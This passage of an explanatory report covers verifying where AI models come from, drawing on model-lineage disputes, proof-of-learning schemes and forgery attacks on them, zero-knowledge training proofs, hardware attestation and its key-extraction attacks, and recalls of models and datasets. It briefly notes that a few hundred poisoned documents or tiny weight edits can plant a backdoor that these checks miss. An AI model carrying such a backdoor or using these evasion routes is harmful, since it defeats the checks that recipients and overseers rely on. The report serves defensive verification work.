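Nex's other evidence came from conversations with the published model, which had a built-in instruction telling it that it was Rio. When Nex removed the instruction, the model called itself Nex 79 per cent of the time and never called itself Rio. It also recited, word for word, a background story that Nex had written for its own model. The name alone would be weak evidence, since a model can pick up another model's name from text in its training data. The story is stronger evidence, though the model could still have learned it from training on answers from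 Nex's model.

IplanRIO apologised on Hugging Face and said, according to the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe, that it had mistakenly uploaded a merged model that it used as a baseline for comparison. This admission settled that the file was a merge. But neither the admission nor tests on the uploaded weights can show whether IplanRIO had also trained a model of its own, as its explanation implies, or which model had earned the advertised scores. Nex said that anyone could use its model as long as they gave credit, so an honest model card would have avoided the dispute.

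### Quasar and a base model missing from the advertising

A closed model leaves outsiders with much less to examine. On 2 September 2026 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing released Quasar 438B and promoted it as the highest-scoring European model. According to 杨 (2026), in *西班牙公司推出 Quasar 438B 模型，1M 词元上下文*, the weights were not public, so customers could use the model only through the company's service. Users of X soon added a note to the company's post saying that the model might derive from GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

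Nobody outside Multiverse could run a weight test, and the training-order test would have required Zhipu's training records. However, Multiverse's own technical blog acknowledged GLM-5.2 as the base model, according to 紫牛新闻's *欧洲最强”大模型遭群嘲* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. The company's social media posts did not mention GLM-5.2, an omission critics complained about because the posts did include a European flag.

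Multiverse had a reasonable case for claiming some of the credit, since it had done real work on the model and openly stated that there was a base model. Multiverse Computing's *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data* describes how the company ran its flagship model through its compression process again, trained it on more data, and removed political refusals "inherited from its base model". The complaint was that the disclosure was not prominent enough, as if a dealer had named a part's true manufacturer only in the remarks box. A buyer who read the promotional posts but not the technical blog would have missed the disclosure.

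### Why these tests cannot settle claims of distillation

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. The new model may start from its own random weights and never contain any of the other model's. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count such models as independent, so a negative result on their test does not rule out distillation. A positive result would suggest copied weights instead.

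This limitation matters in the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AI researchers criticized American claims that Moonshot had distilled US models. The researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and, in some cases, to K3's own technical innovations. In September, OpenAI made its own accusation of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

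K3's weights are public, but OpenAI's strongest models are closed, so outsiders can't compare the two sets of weights to check for direct copying. Similar answers would not prove much, because models trained on similar data can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own fine-tune, as Kuditipudi and colleagues found. Better evidence would be OpenAI's records of who sent its models large numbers of questions, together with Moonshot's records of what it trained on. An outsider would need access to both.

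## Evidence from the training run: protected hardware and proofs of training

Moonshot's training records could help settle OpenAI's accusation, but only if outsiders had reason to believe them. A developer can write a false training log after the event, just as Sapa's staff typed passing results for metal that had failed. Tests on the finished weights can't replace the log, because they can't recover everything the developer trained on.

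A developer can provide evidence that a training log is accurate in three ways. It can save enough detail for an outsider to repeat parts of the training, supply a mathematical proof that each step followed the stated rules, or train on a processor that signs a statement of which program it ran.

### Repeating parts of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a training record mainly for ownership disputes. A thief who copies a finished model doesn't have the stages it went through, and the researchers argued that inventing them would cost at least as much as training honestly. The scheme works as follows:

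1. The trainer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the data items that went into each step, and hashes of those items.
2. The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. Random weights should follow the stated statistical distribution. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own record.
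4. For each pass through the data, the verifier picks the intervals in which the weights changed most. It repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each one and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The check on the starting weights stops a thief from passing off a stolen model as their own by training it for a few more steps and claiming that the stolen weights were a random starting point. It would also help with a gap in AIBoMGen's bills of materials, which don't show how a developer made an uploaded base model.

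Most developers save checkpoints anyway, so keeping the record adds little work, but it needs storage space. A hundred checkpoints of a model with seven billion weights take up 1.4 terabytes.

A trainer with private data can publish only the hashes and show the verifier just the items it needs. If the trainer made E passes and the verifier repeats a share r of each, the verifier will see an expected share of 1 − (1 − r)ᴱ of the dataset. The clinic company made three passes over its notes, so a verifier who repeated 5 per cent of each pass would see about 14 per cent of the notes.

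### How forgers exploited the tolerance

Repeating an interval rarely produces exactly the same weights, so the verifier has to accept a small difference. An attack by Zhang and colleagues exploited this tolerance. Suppose a forger has a stolen model whose weights are a distance of 10 from a chosen starting point, and the verifier accepts errors of up to 0.1. The forger invents 199 checkpoints in a straight line between the two, each 0.05 from the next, then alters the training data so that training on it hardly changes the weights. When the verifier repeats any interval, the weights stay close to where they started and end up about 0.05 from the next checkpoint, which is within the accepted error, so the forgery passes.

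*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that this attack needed long intervals and a loose tolerance. In one of Zhang's experiments, the weights could differ by 10 per cent after 100 steps. The attack stopped working when Fang's team cut both figures to a tenth.

However, Fang and colleagues devised attacks that needed less computation and worked under many different settings. One weakness was the rule that the verifier repeats the intervals in which the weights changed most. A forger who knows this rule can control which intervals are checked, for example by doing a little honest training that changes the weights a lot and faking the rest. All seven designers of the original scheme took part in this work.

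Choosing intervals at random would remove that weakness, but Fang's team concluded that nobody can yet prove such a scheme secure, because nobody has a precise model of how hardware noise affects training. The team also found no practical way for someone who has the final weights to construct a convincing history with less computation than training takes, though whether this is possible remains an open question.

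### Why repeated training gives different weights

The differences come largely from rounding. If you keep four significant figures and add 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, each 0.4 disappears and the answer is 1,000. If you add the two small numbers first, the answer is 1,001. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of GPU and the software. Training repeats such sums so many times that small differences can grow.

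One remedy is to calculate at higher precision than necessary and then round, which removes most of the differences. Differences remain when a value falls almost exactly halfway between two rounded numbers. If one GPU gets 1.2349 and another gets 1.2351, rounding to two decimal places gives 1.23 and 1.24. The trainer therefore has to record which way it rounded the close cases, so the verifier can round them the same way.

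As with quantized copies, an exact repeat would reveal even small changes made by a forger. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of ways to verify AI computations, describes another check that exact repetition makes possible. Several providers run the same job, and a referee can settle any disagreement by finding the first step at which two runs differ and repeating only that step. In a run of 18,000 steps, halving the search range each time would find that step in at most 15 comparisons.

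This method needs only one honest provider, but somebody has to pay for at least two full training runs. That may be reasonable for a small fine-tune, but it would be very expensive for a large model trained from scratch.

### Checking which data the trainer used

A recipient usually cares more about which data a model was trained on than about who trained it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) extends the earlier scheme to verify that data. The trainer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier runs two new tests before deciding which training intervals to repeat.

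The order of the data depends on the data itself. The trainer hashes every item, joins the hashes and a random number together, and hashes the result to get a seed, which determines both the starting weights and the order of the items. This prevents a forger from taking existing weights and inventing data to fit them, because changing even a comma in one document would change the seed and produce a completely different order in which the model should have seen the data.

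*The memory test*, like the lineage test based on training order, relies on language models predicting a text slightly better soon after training on it. The verifier calculates

memorization = average loss on unused text − loss on the item,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Suppose the average loss on unused text is 3.20. A document has a loss of 3.21 at the checkpoint before the trainer used it and 3.05 at the one after, so its memorization jumps from −0.01 to 0.15. If the checkpoint is an invention, there should be no such jump.

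The researchers tried several kinds of false record on GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million weights.

| False record | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Two separate training runs joined together | A sudden change in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No jump in memorization |
| Data that the trainer claimed to use but skipped | Too many items with little memorization |
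| Extra data that the trainer did not declare | An unusually large change in the weights, which retraining confirmed |

The new tests require 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training when the verifier samples 1 per cent of the data. GPT-2's training had 18 intervals, so repeating one would add another 5.6 per cent of the original computation.

The memory test doesn't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. Choi and colleagues detected additions by retraining, for instance when they added 5 per cent computer code to a single interval. They accept that a modest addition to a few intervals would escape detection. Each interval contained about 490 million tokens, so a pirated textbook of 200,000 tokens would make up 0.04 per cent of one. The 250 poisoned documents that can plant a backdoor would be almost as hard to find. A forger could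 also insert a backdoor by making very small changes to the weights.

The scheme doesn't work for reinforcement learning because the model produces much of the data during training, so nobody can fix the data's order in advance. This gap is larger now than it was in 2023. For example, Moonshot's description of Kimi K3.1 Pro covers both ordinary training text and reinforcement-learning tasks, and this kind of record could support only the part about text.

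The verifier must also see confidential data and have hardware that can repeat part of the run. Choi's team suggests doing the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Even then, few recipients could run the checks themselves, so most would have to rely on an auditor's report.

### Proving each step mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The clinic company could use one to show that its model came from open-base-7b and a particular set of notes, without letting anyone read the notes. Recipients wouldn't have to repeat any training or trust the company's hardware.

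Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, built such a system for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of extra ones. For each training step:

1. The trainer publishes commitments to the weights, the data and the intermediate results. A commitment is a short value that prevents the trainer from changing the data later but doesn't reveal it.
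2. It proves that it calculated the model's predictions correctly from those weights and data.
3. It proves that it correctly worked out how each extra weight should change to reduce the error.
4. It proves that it made those changes.

Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, in which every result is a long sum. The sumcheck method can check a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds. In each round, the trainer must answer a random challenge consistently with its previous answer. The challenges are drawn from about 10 to the power of 76 possible numbers, so a trainer with a false sum has practically no chance of passing. For functions that are awkward to express as sums and products, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

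The proofs take much longer to make than to check. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, Liao's team needed between 122 and 249 seconds on one data-centre GPU to prove one training step on one text. Making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking a proof took less than four seconds. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about a thousand times that of the training step.

The clinic company would need 120,000 such steps for three passes over 40,000 notes. For a model with seven billion weights, the commitments took 232 seconds, so each step would need at least 354 seconds in total. Proving them all would take one GPU about 16 months, or 100 GPUs about five days if they proved separate steps in parallel. That is possible, but it would cost far more than the fine-tuning.

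*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues list the size of its model as not reported. Proving ordinary training, which changes every weight, is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image model from the previous decade.

Liang's team proves only what the finished model can do, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and the developer commits to the model's weights. The auditor reveals the test material only after that commitment, so the developer can't train on it. The developer then runs the model and proves the score. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how long the training took.

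| Work | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step on one text | 13 billion weights | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step | Unclear | 17–31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | A score on the auditor's texts | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |

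A proof of the score helps establish whether the model is fit for use, but not how the developer made it. Liang's timings cover only the model's main operations, so a complete proof would take longer.

A proof of training prevents more kinds of forgery. The trainer can't skip steps, use different settings or start from a different base model, as long as the recipient has confirmed that the commitments match the right files. These systems first convert the weights to whole numbers or a similar fixed format, and the proof applies to the converted model. A recipient who receives the usual floating-point file therefore still has to check that it corresponds to the converted model.

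### Letting the processor sign

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps a program separate from the rest of the machine, including its operating system, and usually encrypts the program's memory. A developer could use one to document training as follows:

1. The hardware hashes the training program as it loads.
2. The program hashes the base model and the dataset, trains the model, and hashes the finished weights.
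3. The processor signs a report containing the program's hash, details of the machine's state, and the hashes that the program supplied.
4. The recipient checks the signature, compares the program's hash with that of a training program it trusts, and compares the weights hash with the delivered file.

The program's hash alone wouldn't show which data the developer used. The report from an Intel TDX processor has room for the other hashes because it has five measurement fields, four of which software can update while it runs, according to *They don't care about this* (2026). AI training also needs GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the recipient checks separate reports from the Intel processor and the Nvidia GPU.

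The chip maker vouches for the report's signing key through a chain of certificates that leads back to the maker's own root certificate, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains. With protected hardware, recipients have to trust Intel, AMD or Nvidia rather than the operator of a platform like AIBoMGen. They also need a current list of approved programs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that an outdated list weakens the evidence.

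Protected hardware can run any training program, including reinforcement learning, and can keep the data private. It is also far faster than generating a zero-knowledge proof. The hardware has to encrypt data that moves between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs, so the slowdown probably depends on how much data the job moves. There seems to be no agreed figure for the slowdown in large training runs.

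If the hardware works as intended, a developer can't alter the report or falsely claim to have run an approved program. The developer could still train the model further on another machine, but then the weights would no longer match the signed hash.

### Genuine keys in the wrong hands

In October 2025, researchers announced that they had extracted the secret keys behind these reports from current server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes taking keys from machines that Intel rated as fully trusted and up to date. The attack requires physical access, but the equipment costs under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

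Someone with such a key can sign a report for any program on any computer, and every signature in it will be valid. The researchers also ran AI software with no protection and passed Nvidia's check by using a report from a different computer. Asking Safran exposed AOG's certificate as a forgery, but here the chip maker's own certificates would confirm that the key is genuine.

The vendors didn't promise a fix. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel indicated a software update couldn't solve the problem on existing processors.

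This position makes sense for a company that rents a server in a guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers. It is less reassuring for someone who receives a model, because a developer that trains on its own servers has both physical access to them and a reason to lie.

Researchers have since found more attacks. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker with physical access could forge reports on Intel TDX. Two other attacks, both on AMD processors, need only software, so a dishonest cloud company could carry them out remotely. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one in April (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes the other, from September, which can also forge valid reports.

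AMD does treat software attacks as its responsibility, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes for the flaw behind Fabricked. AMD has also made at least one exception for physical attacks. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers updates from December 2025 for a flaw that AMD considered outside its threat model. Recipients should therefore check the firmware version in a report and reject machines that lack the fixes.

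Updates won't help once someone has physically extracted a key. A recipient who accepts reports from every genuine Intel processor relies on the physical security of all of them. Chuang's team suggests accepting only particular processors in buildings known to be secure, or at least verifying that the machine is in a trusted cloud. Both options require trusting the company that guards the building, so the report is most convincing when that company has no stake in the model.

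A genuine report can also mislead someone about which machine they are using. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, 2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to an internet connection. None stopped an attacker from showing a customer one machine's report while connecting them to another. A hospital that sends patient notes to a fine-tuning service could expose them to such an attacker. The risk is smaller for someone who only receives the finished model, because the hash in the report identifies the weights regardless of which machine delivered them.

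### False data in an honest run

None of these methods checks whether a dataset is labelled correctly. Suppose the clinic company copies the pirated textbook into its folder of clinic notes, then hashes the folder, trains honestly and keeps perfect records. A verifier who repeats an interval of the training will get matching weights, because the verifier is using the same files. A zero-knowledge proof will be valid, and a protected processor will sign the correct hashes, even though the folder's label is false.

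An auditor with a training transcript can read the data and may notice problems in it. Much of the appeal of zero-knowledge proofs and protected hardware is that the company can keep its data secret, but then nobody outside the company might ever look at it.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a proposal for letting auditors ask questions about data they can't see. A developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later request further calculations and receive proofs that the answers are correct. For example, an auditor could ask whether the notes contain passages from the textbook. But the auditor has to know what to look for, so this wouldn't help much with poisoned documents that nobody has identified.

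If the data came from an outside supplier, a match with the supplier's signed hash would show that the developer used the supplier's files, but the supplier's claims about them could still be false.

The same limit applies to the dispute over Kimi K3. A verified training record could show which texts Moonshot used, but not whether a person or one of OpenAI's models wrote them.

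## Asking the issuer, accrediting suppliers and recalling bad items

A training record can be accurate at every step and still carry a false label for the data, so the recipient eventually has to ask someone who can confirm it. TAP exposed AOG's forgeries by asking Safran, and the aviation industry has since tried to make such questions routine and to inspect parts dealers more strictly. AI has rough counterparts to both, but a bad model is much harder to withdraw than a bad part.

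### Aviation's reforms after AOG Technics

In February 2024 Airbus, American Airlines, Boeing, Delta, GE Aerospace, Safran, StandardAero and United formed the Aviation Supply Chain Integrity Coalition. That October, after studying the AOG case for nine months, the coalition published 13 recommendations. Fortune (2024) reported that they included more secure digital records, stronger supplier accreditation and better ways to confirm that a part is authentic.

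The coalition wanted companies to carry out five of the recommendations within two years. About halfway through that period, GE Aerospace's *Aviation Coalition Report Shows Progress Implementing Recommendations to Prevent Unapproved Parts* (2025) reported that 90 per cent of survey respondents were using suppliers that met voluntary accreditation standards. Seventy per cent had taken steps towards digital release certificates or other digital checks, and the rest intended to do so.

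These figures are weak evidence of progress. The respondents included the coalition's own members, and a company can "move towards" digital certificates without issuing one. The accreditation figure is not very reassuring either, because AOG was an accredited supplier. By November 2026 the two years were over, and Aviation Week's *Working Groups Advance Parts Integrity Work* reported that the coalition's groups were still working on accreditation, document traceability and electronic certificates.

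### The first electronic certificate

The FAA has permitted electronic release certificates since 2009. In October 2025 Boeing sent Southwest Airlines a newly serviced battery for a 737 with one of these certificates. The data went through a platform run by Aeroxchange. The platform lets an issuer write the certificate, sends it to the customer and displays it in a familiar form such as PDF. Aviation Week's *First Electronic 8130-3 Issued, Marking Digital Records Milestone* calls this the first shipment of any part with a digital release certificate.

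That is hard to reconcile with an August 2023 survey reported in IATA's *Adopting Aircraft Electronic Records*. About 28 per cent of airlines and 40 per cent of repair shops said they used electronic certificates at least sometimes, and the question excluded scans of paper forms. Some respondents may have counted PDFs with electronic signatures, or Aviation Week may have meant the first certificate sent as structured data. Either way, most of the industry was still using paper.

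Boeing planned to add wheels and brakes next. Each of its eight other service centres needs its own FAA approval to keep electronic records, and Aeroxchange expects electronic and paper forms to coexist while companies switch over. A forger can therefore keep using paper, much as someone who alters a model can delete its signature. Buyers can rule out forged paper forms only when an issuer has gone fully electronic and they know to refuse any paper form in its name.

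Another proposal is to keep certificates on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to rewrite. SAE International's *Overview of Blockchain-Based Digital Authorized Release Certificate* (2025) offers guidance on this but sets no standard. A blockchain would also preserve any false certificates added to it.

### Which forgeries a signed certificate would stop

If every issuer put a digital signature on its electronic certificates, the effect on the five forms of forgery would be uneven.

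| Form of forgery | Would a signature stop it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Altered genuine certificate | Yes, because any edit breaks the signature | The TAP certificates that Zamora edited |
| Invented issuer | Yes, if buyers accept only the keys of known issuers | The signatory who did not work at Safran |
| Genuine certificate attached to another item | Not by itself | One customer's test result used for another's order at Sapa |
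| False statement by an authorised issuer | No | The parts that Fernandez certified from photographs |
| Honest certificate based on a false one | Only if the earlier document needed a signature too | Parts made from the Chinese titanium |

Most of AOG's known forgeries were of the first two types, so the reform suits the case that prompted it. But Zamora could have adapted by buying a few genuine parts and reusing their certificates unedited.

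A shared register could catch some of this reuse by counting the parts sold under each certificate. If a certificate covers 50 bolts and its holders have sold 80, someone has used it to sell bolts it doesn't cover. The register would have to record every legitimate split of a bulk shipment, which sellers now document with photocopies of the certificate.

### Looking up the signatory

A large engine shop receives too many certificates to phone the issuer about each one. GE Aerospace said in September 2025 that it would give its repair shops a tool that verifies a signatory's identity, employment and authority to sign. The certificate for AOG's damper would presumably have failed this check on arrival. GE's earlier software compares the fields on maintenance paperwork with other records, so it needs a database that the company can treat as authoritative.

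A proposed query service would let other companies do something similar. A recipient would submit a certificate's fields and learn whether they match the issuer's records, so the service could expose a changed part number as well as a false name. Ideally it would answer only yes or no, because a service that supplied the correct order number for a part would be very useful to a forger.

A lookup is reliable only if somebody keeps the database up to date. C.A.S.E.'s *FAA A&P Annual Verification Process* (2024), an alert from an industry group that evaluates suppliers, describes a repair station employee who was signing Forms 8130-3 although the FAA had suspended the employee's mechanic's certificate several years earlier. The employer did not know about the suspension, and the FAA's website still showed the certificate as active, so a buyer who checked with both the employer and the regulator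 would have got the wrong answer from both.

The publisher of an AI model can answer the same question with much less effort. Suppose the clinic company posts a signed list of the hashes of every file it has released. A hospital that gets a copy of the model from anywhere can compute its hash and look for it on the list without contacting the company. The list should include old and withdrawn versions, marked as such, so that a genuine old copy doesn't look like a forgery.

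The list of hashes should not come from the same place as the model. Meta's download script for Llama 2 fetched the hashes along with the weights, which catches an incomplete download but not an attacker who replaced both. Meta also used MD5, an old hash method that lets attackers construct two different files with the same hash.

Model hubs such as Hugging Face mark some organisations' accounts as verified. The mark is evidence that the named organisation controls the account, which helps a recipient avoid an impostor with a similar name. It does not mean that the hub has examined the organisation's models or confirmed the information on their model cards. Someone with a stolen login can upload a file under the same mark, and the mark doesn't cover a quantized copy on a hobbyist's account.

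Many fine-tuned models are published under pseudonyms. A recipient can write to the publisher, but the reply may be no more reliable than the emails from AOG's invented quality director.

### The accreditor that approved AOG

An airline that cannot judge a dealer itself can rely on an accreditor, an outside company that audits the dealer's procedures. Robert Pina, president of the Florida accreditor Transonic Aviation Consultants, told Bloomberg that his company had reviewed and accredited AOG in 2021, according to Air Freight News. By then, Zamora had been selling parts with false certificates for about two years.

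Transonic was one of four organisations the FAA accepted as auditors of parts distributors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aircraft-Parts Accreditor of AOG Exits Business, FAA Says* (2024). From 17 to 19 January 2024, five months after the AOG case became public, FAA staff watched Transonic perform two audits and examined its records and its own quality standard, TAC-2000. They concluded that it was not following all the required procedures. On 23 January Transonic told the FAA that it could no longer comply and had paused all activities, and on 29 January it left the programme.

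On 23 April, the FAA announced the removal of Transonic and its standard in a notice titled *Removal of Transonic Aviation Consultants from Advisory Circular (AC) 00-56B*. Distributors that Transonic had accredited could keep their status until it expired or until 24 January 2025, whichever came first. The FAA recommended no action to people who had bought parts from these distributors.

That was lenient, since the FAA had just found the audits behind those accreditations unreliable. The likely reasoning is that a poor audit of a dealer doesn't make the dealer's parts bad, and regulators had already ordered a separate search for AOG's parts. But a buyer who checked the public list in the summer of 2024 could have found dealers whose only auditor had closed.

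The notice gives no details of Transonic's failures and does not mention AOG, so it is unclear whether a better auditor would have caught Zamora. An auditor who asked to meet the quality manager might have, because the judge thought no such person existed, but checking only that each part had a certificate on file would have revealed nothing wrong.

### The case for voluntary accreditation

The American programme began as an alternative to regulation. In 1993 a senior FAA official endorsed voluntary industry oversight of distributors, and the FAA set up the programme three years later. Its stated aims were to give aircraft owners a ready source of acceptable parts without adding to their costs or using the FAA's limited resources. The FAA also counts accreditation in an airline's favour if the airline reports that it may have broken the rules with a part from an accredited distributor.

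Supporters can point out that the AOG parts reached fewer than 1 per cent of CFM56 engines. Aviation Week's *How To Eliminate Unapproved Parts In Aviation*, a podcast with the coalition's co-chair Robert Sumwalt, opened with the view that "the system largely worked, but there was a gap". That is fair to the search for the parts but overstates the system's success at prevention, since the scheme ran for four and a half years and came to light partly by chance.

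A better argument for the voluntary approach is that official approval doesn't stop fraud either. Fernandez had FAA authority when he signed his false forms.

The weakness of accreditation is that the distributor chooses its accreditor and pays all the costs, so a strict accreditor risks losing business to a lenient one. Accreditors therefore need oversight too. A draft revision of the FAA's *Voluntary Industry Distributor Accreditation Program* has FAA staff assess accreditors and distributors periodically, "as deemed necessary". New accreditors would have to notify the FAA before their first five audits so that its staff could attend. The draft would also require the first audit and the renewal audit every three years to take place at the distributor's premises, which a company with a virtual office might have struggled to arrange.

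The FAA still lists the 2015 version, *Voluntary Industry Distributor Accreditation Program with Change 1*, as active. That version already required the FAA to monitor the programme, so the written duty may matter less than how often FAA staff attend audits.

None of the draft's 24 minimum requirements for distributors requires them to ask the named issuer whether a certificate is genuine. A distributor must train its staff to recognise suspect parts, keep the documents it receives, and have a process for dealing with duplicate certificates. It may certify copies of documents as accurate, but the draft warns that a certified copy offers no guarantee if the original document is false.

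The Aviation Suppliers Association (2026), which runs one of the accreditation programmes, recorded faults in 80 per cent of its 851 audits in 2025, compared with 56 per cent of 460 audits in 2022. In the first five months of 2026 the share was 63 per cent. In 2024 first-time applicants averaged about 6.5 faults each, while distributors already in the programme averaged 2.4. This suggests that joining improves a company's procedures, although the average may also be lower because the weakest companies drop out. The totals don't separate a missing training record from a forged certificate.

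The association also manages the FAA's public list of accredited distributors. According to the Aviation Suppliers Association's *FAA AC 00-56 Accredited Companies*, an application to join the list can be as short as two pages, consisting of a covering letter and a signed certificate from the company's accreditor. The list's reliability therefore depends on how reliable the accreditors are.

AirPro News' *CAAC Opens Regulated Pathway for Overseas USM to China* (2026) reports that the Chinese regulator requires compliance with a registry for used parts from abroad by December 2026. Dealers cannot opt out of a compulsory registry, but its operator still needs to examine more than their paperwork.

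### Certificates and evaluations for AI

The closest AI equivalent to a distributor's accreditation is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor examines the company's records, risk assessments and policies, and checks whether staff follow them. As with AOG, certifying the company doesn't guarantee any particular item it supplies. The clinic company could be certified and still release a model trained on the pirated textbook.

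Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers themselves. Written requirements do not guarantee compliance, since Transonic was also subject to written rules.

Other schemes cover a single narrow question. Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded in 2024, certifies companies whose generative models use training data with the rights holders' consent. It relies largely on the company's written account of where the data came from. This provides some assurance, because a company that made specific false claims could lose its certificate and its reputation, but less than searching the training data for unlicensed works would.

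Outside evaluators test what a model can do. The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3's hacking ability, for example, did not have to rely on Moonshot's claims about its performance. Such tests help show whether a model is fit for use, but they reveal very little about who made it or what it was made from.

An evaluation also applies only to the version tested. If the evaluators publish the hash of the weights, a recipient can confirm that the delivered file matches. Customers who use a closed model over the internet have no file to hash, and the company can change the weights the day after the test. An evaluation of a base model is poor evidence about the safety of a fine-tune, which may have lost the base model's refusals.

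### Recalling a part and recalling a file

When regulators warned about AOG in August 2023, airlines had to find the parts and remove them from their engines. Both steps were expensive, and GE Aerospace noted that most of the parts had no serial numbers. But each part could be in only one place, so every washer removed left one fewer in service. Distributors in the FAA's programme must be able to pass recall notices to their customers. They must also drill, grind or otherwise damage scrapped parts so nobody can fit them again.

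An unmodified copy of a recalled AI model is far easier to find than a recalled washer. A company can hash every large file on its computers and compare the results with the hash in the recall notice. This would reveal exact copies, even renamed ones, which the company could then delete at almost no cost.

A bad model is difficult to recall from everyone who has a copy. A hub can remove the model from its own servers, but it can't delete or disable copies that people have already downloaded, or stop them from uploading those copies elsewhere.

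A search by hash also misses fine-tunes and quantized copies. Hugging Face shows which models on its site derive from which others, and this could serve as a list of people to warn. But uploaders declare these links themselves, so the list would miss anyone who concealed the base model. A company could also search its bills of materials for the recalled model, or run lineage tests on models it suspects were derived from it.

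### LAION-5B and the models trained on it

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a dataset listing the web addresses and captions of about 5.85 billion images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, that some addresses led to images of child sexual abuse. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

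Among other methods, he used perceptual hashes to compare images with databases of known illegal material. Unlike SHA-256 hashes, these still match after somebody resizes or recompresses an image. They cannot detect images not yet in a database, so his count was probably too low.

LAION took the dataset offline at once, along with its smaller predecessor, LAION-400M. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after using lists from child protection organisations to remove 2,236 links, or about one in every 2.6 million. It suggested that people with the old dataset compare it with the new one and delete any links that the new one didn't include.

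LAION reissued the dataset responsibly and gave the new version its own name, so that people could tell the two apart. But it had no list of everyone with a copy and could not make them act. Many had also downloaded the images, and changing the list of addresses does not affect those copies.

It also didn't change any model that had already learned from the images. The best known was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B and published by the company Runway in October 2022. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on it where feasible, unless the models had added safety measures. He thought the illegal images had probably had some influence, but he was cautious about their effect because a model can combine ideas it learned from separate, legal pictures.

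Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Runway's Hugging Face page for another eight months. Runway removed it the day before LAION published the cleaned dataset, and told the Associated Press that the removal was a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. Runway did not recall the model, and users got no instruction to delete their copies.

The removal broke software that fetched the model from Runway's address. Other users re-uploaded the same weights to Hugging Face under a new account, and developers changed their programs to use that copy. Thousands of fine-tunes also remained available. Stability AI had already released a successor, Stable Diffusion 2.0, in late 2022 after filtering explicit images out of its training data much more strictly, but many people preferred 1.5 and kept building on it.

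*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan, 2021) found that researchers also kept using two collections of images of people, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, after their creators withdrew them in 2019. Some of that use was through copies and altered versions on other sites.

Recall works better when one company holds all the copies. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos, after accusing the company of misleading users. Everalbum had not published the weights, so an order to one company could cover every copy. The European Commission can order the recall of a general-purpose model under the AI Act. If the model's weights were open, the order would bind the developer but not cover copies on private computers.
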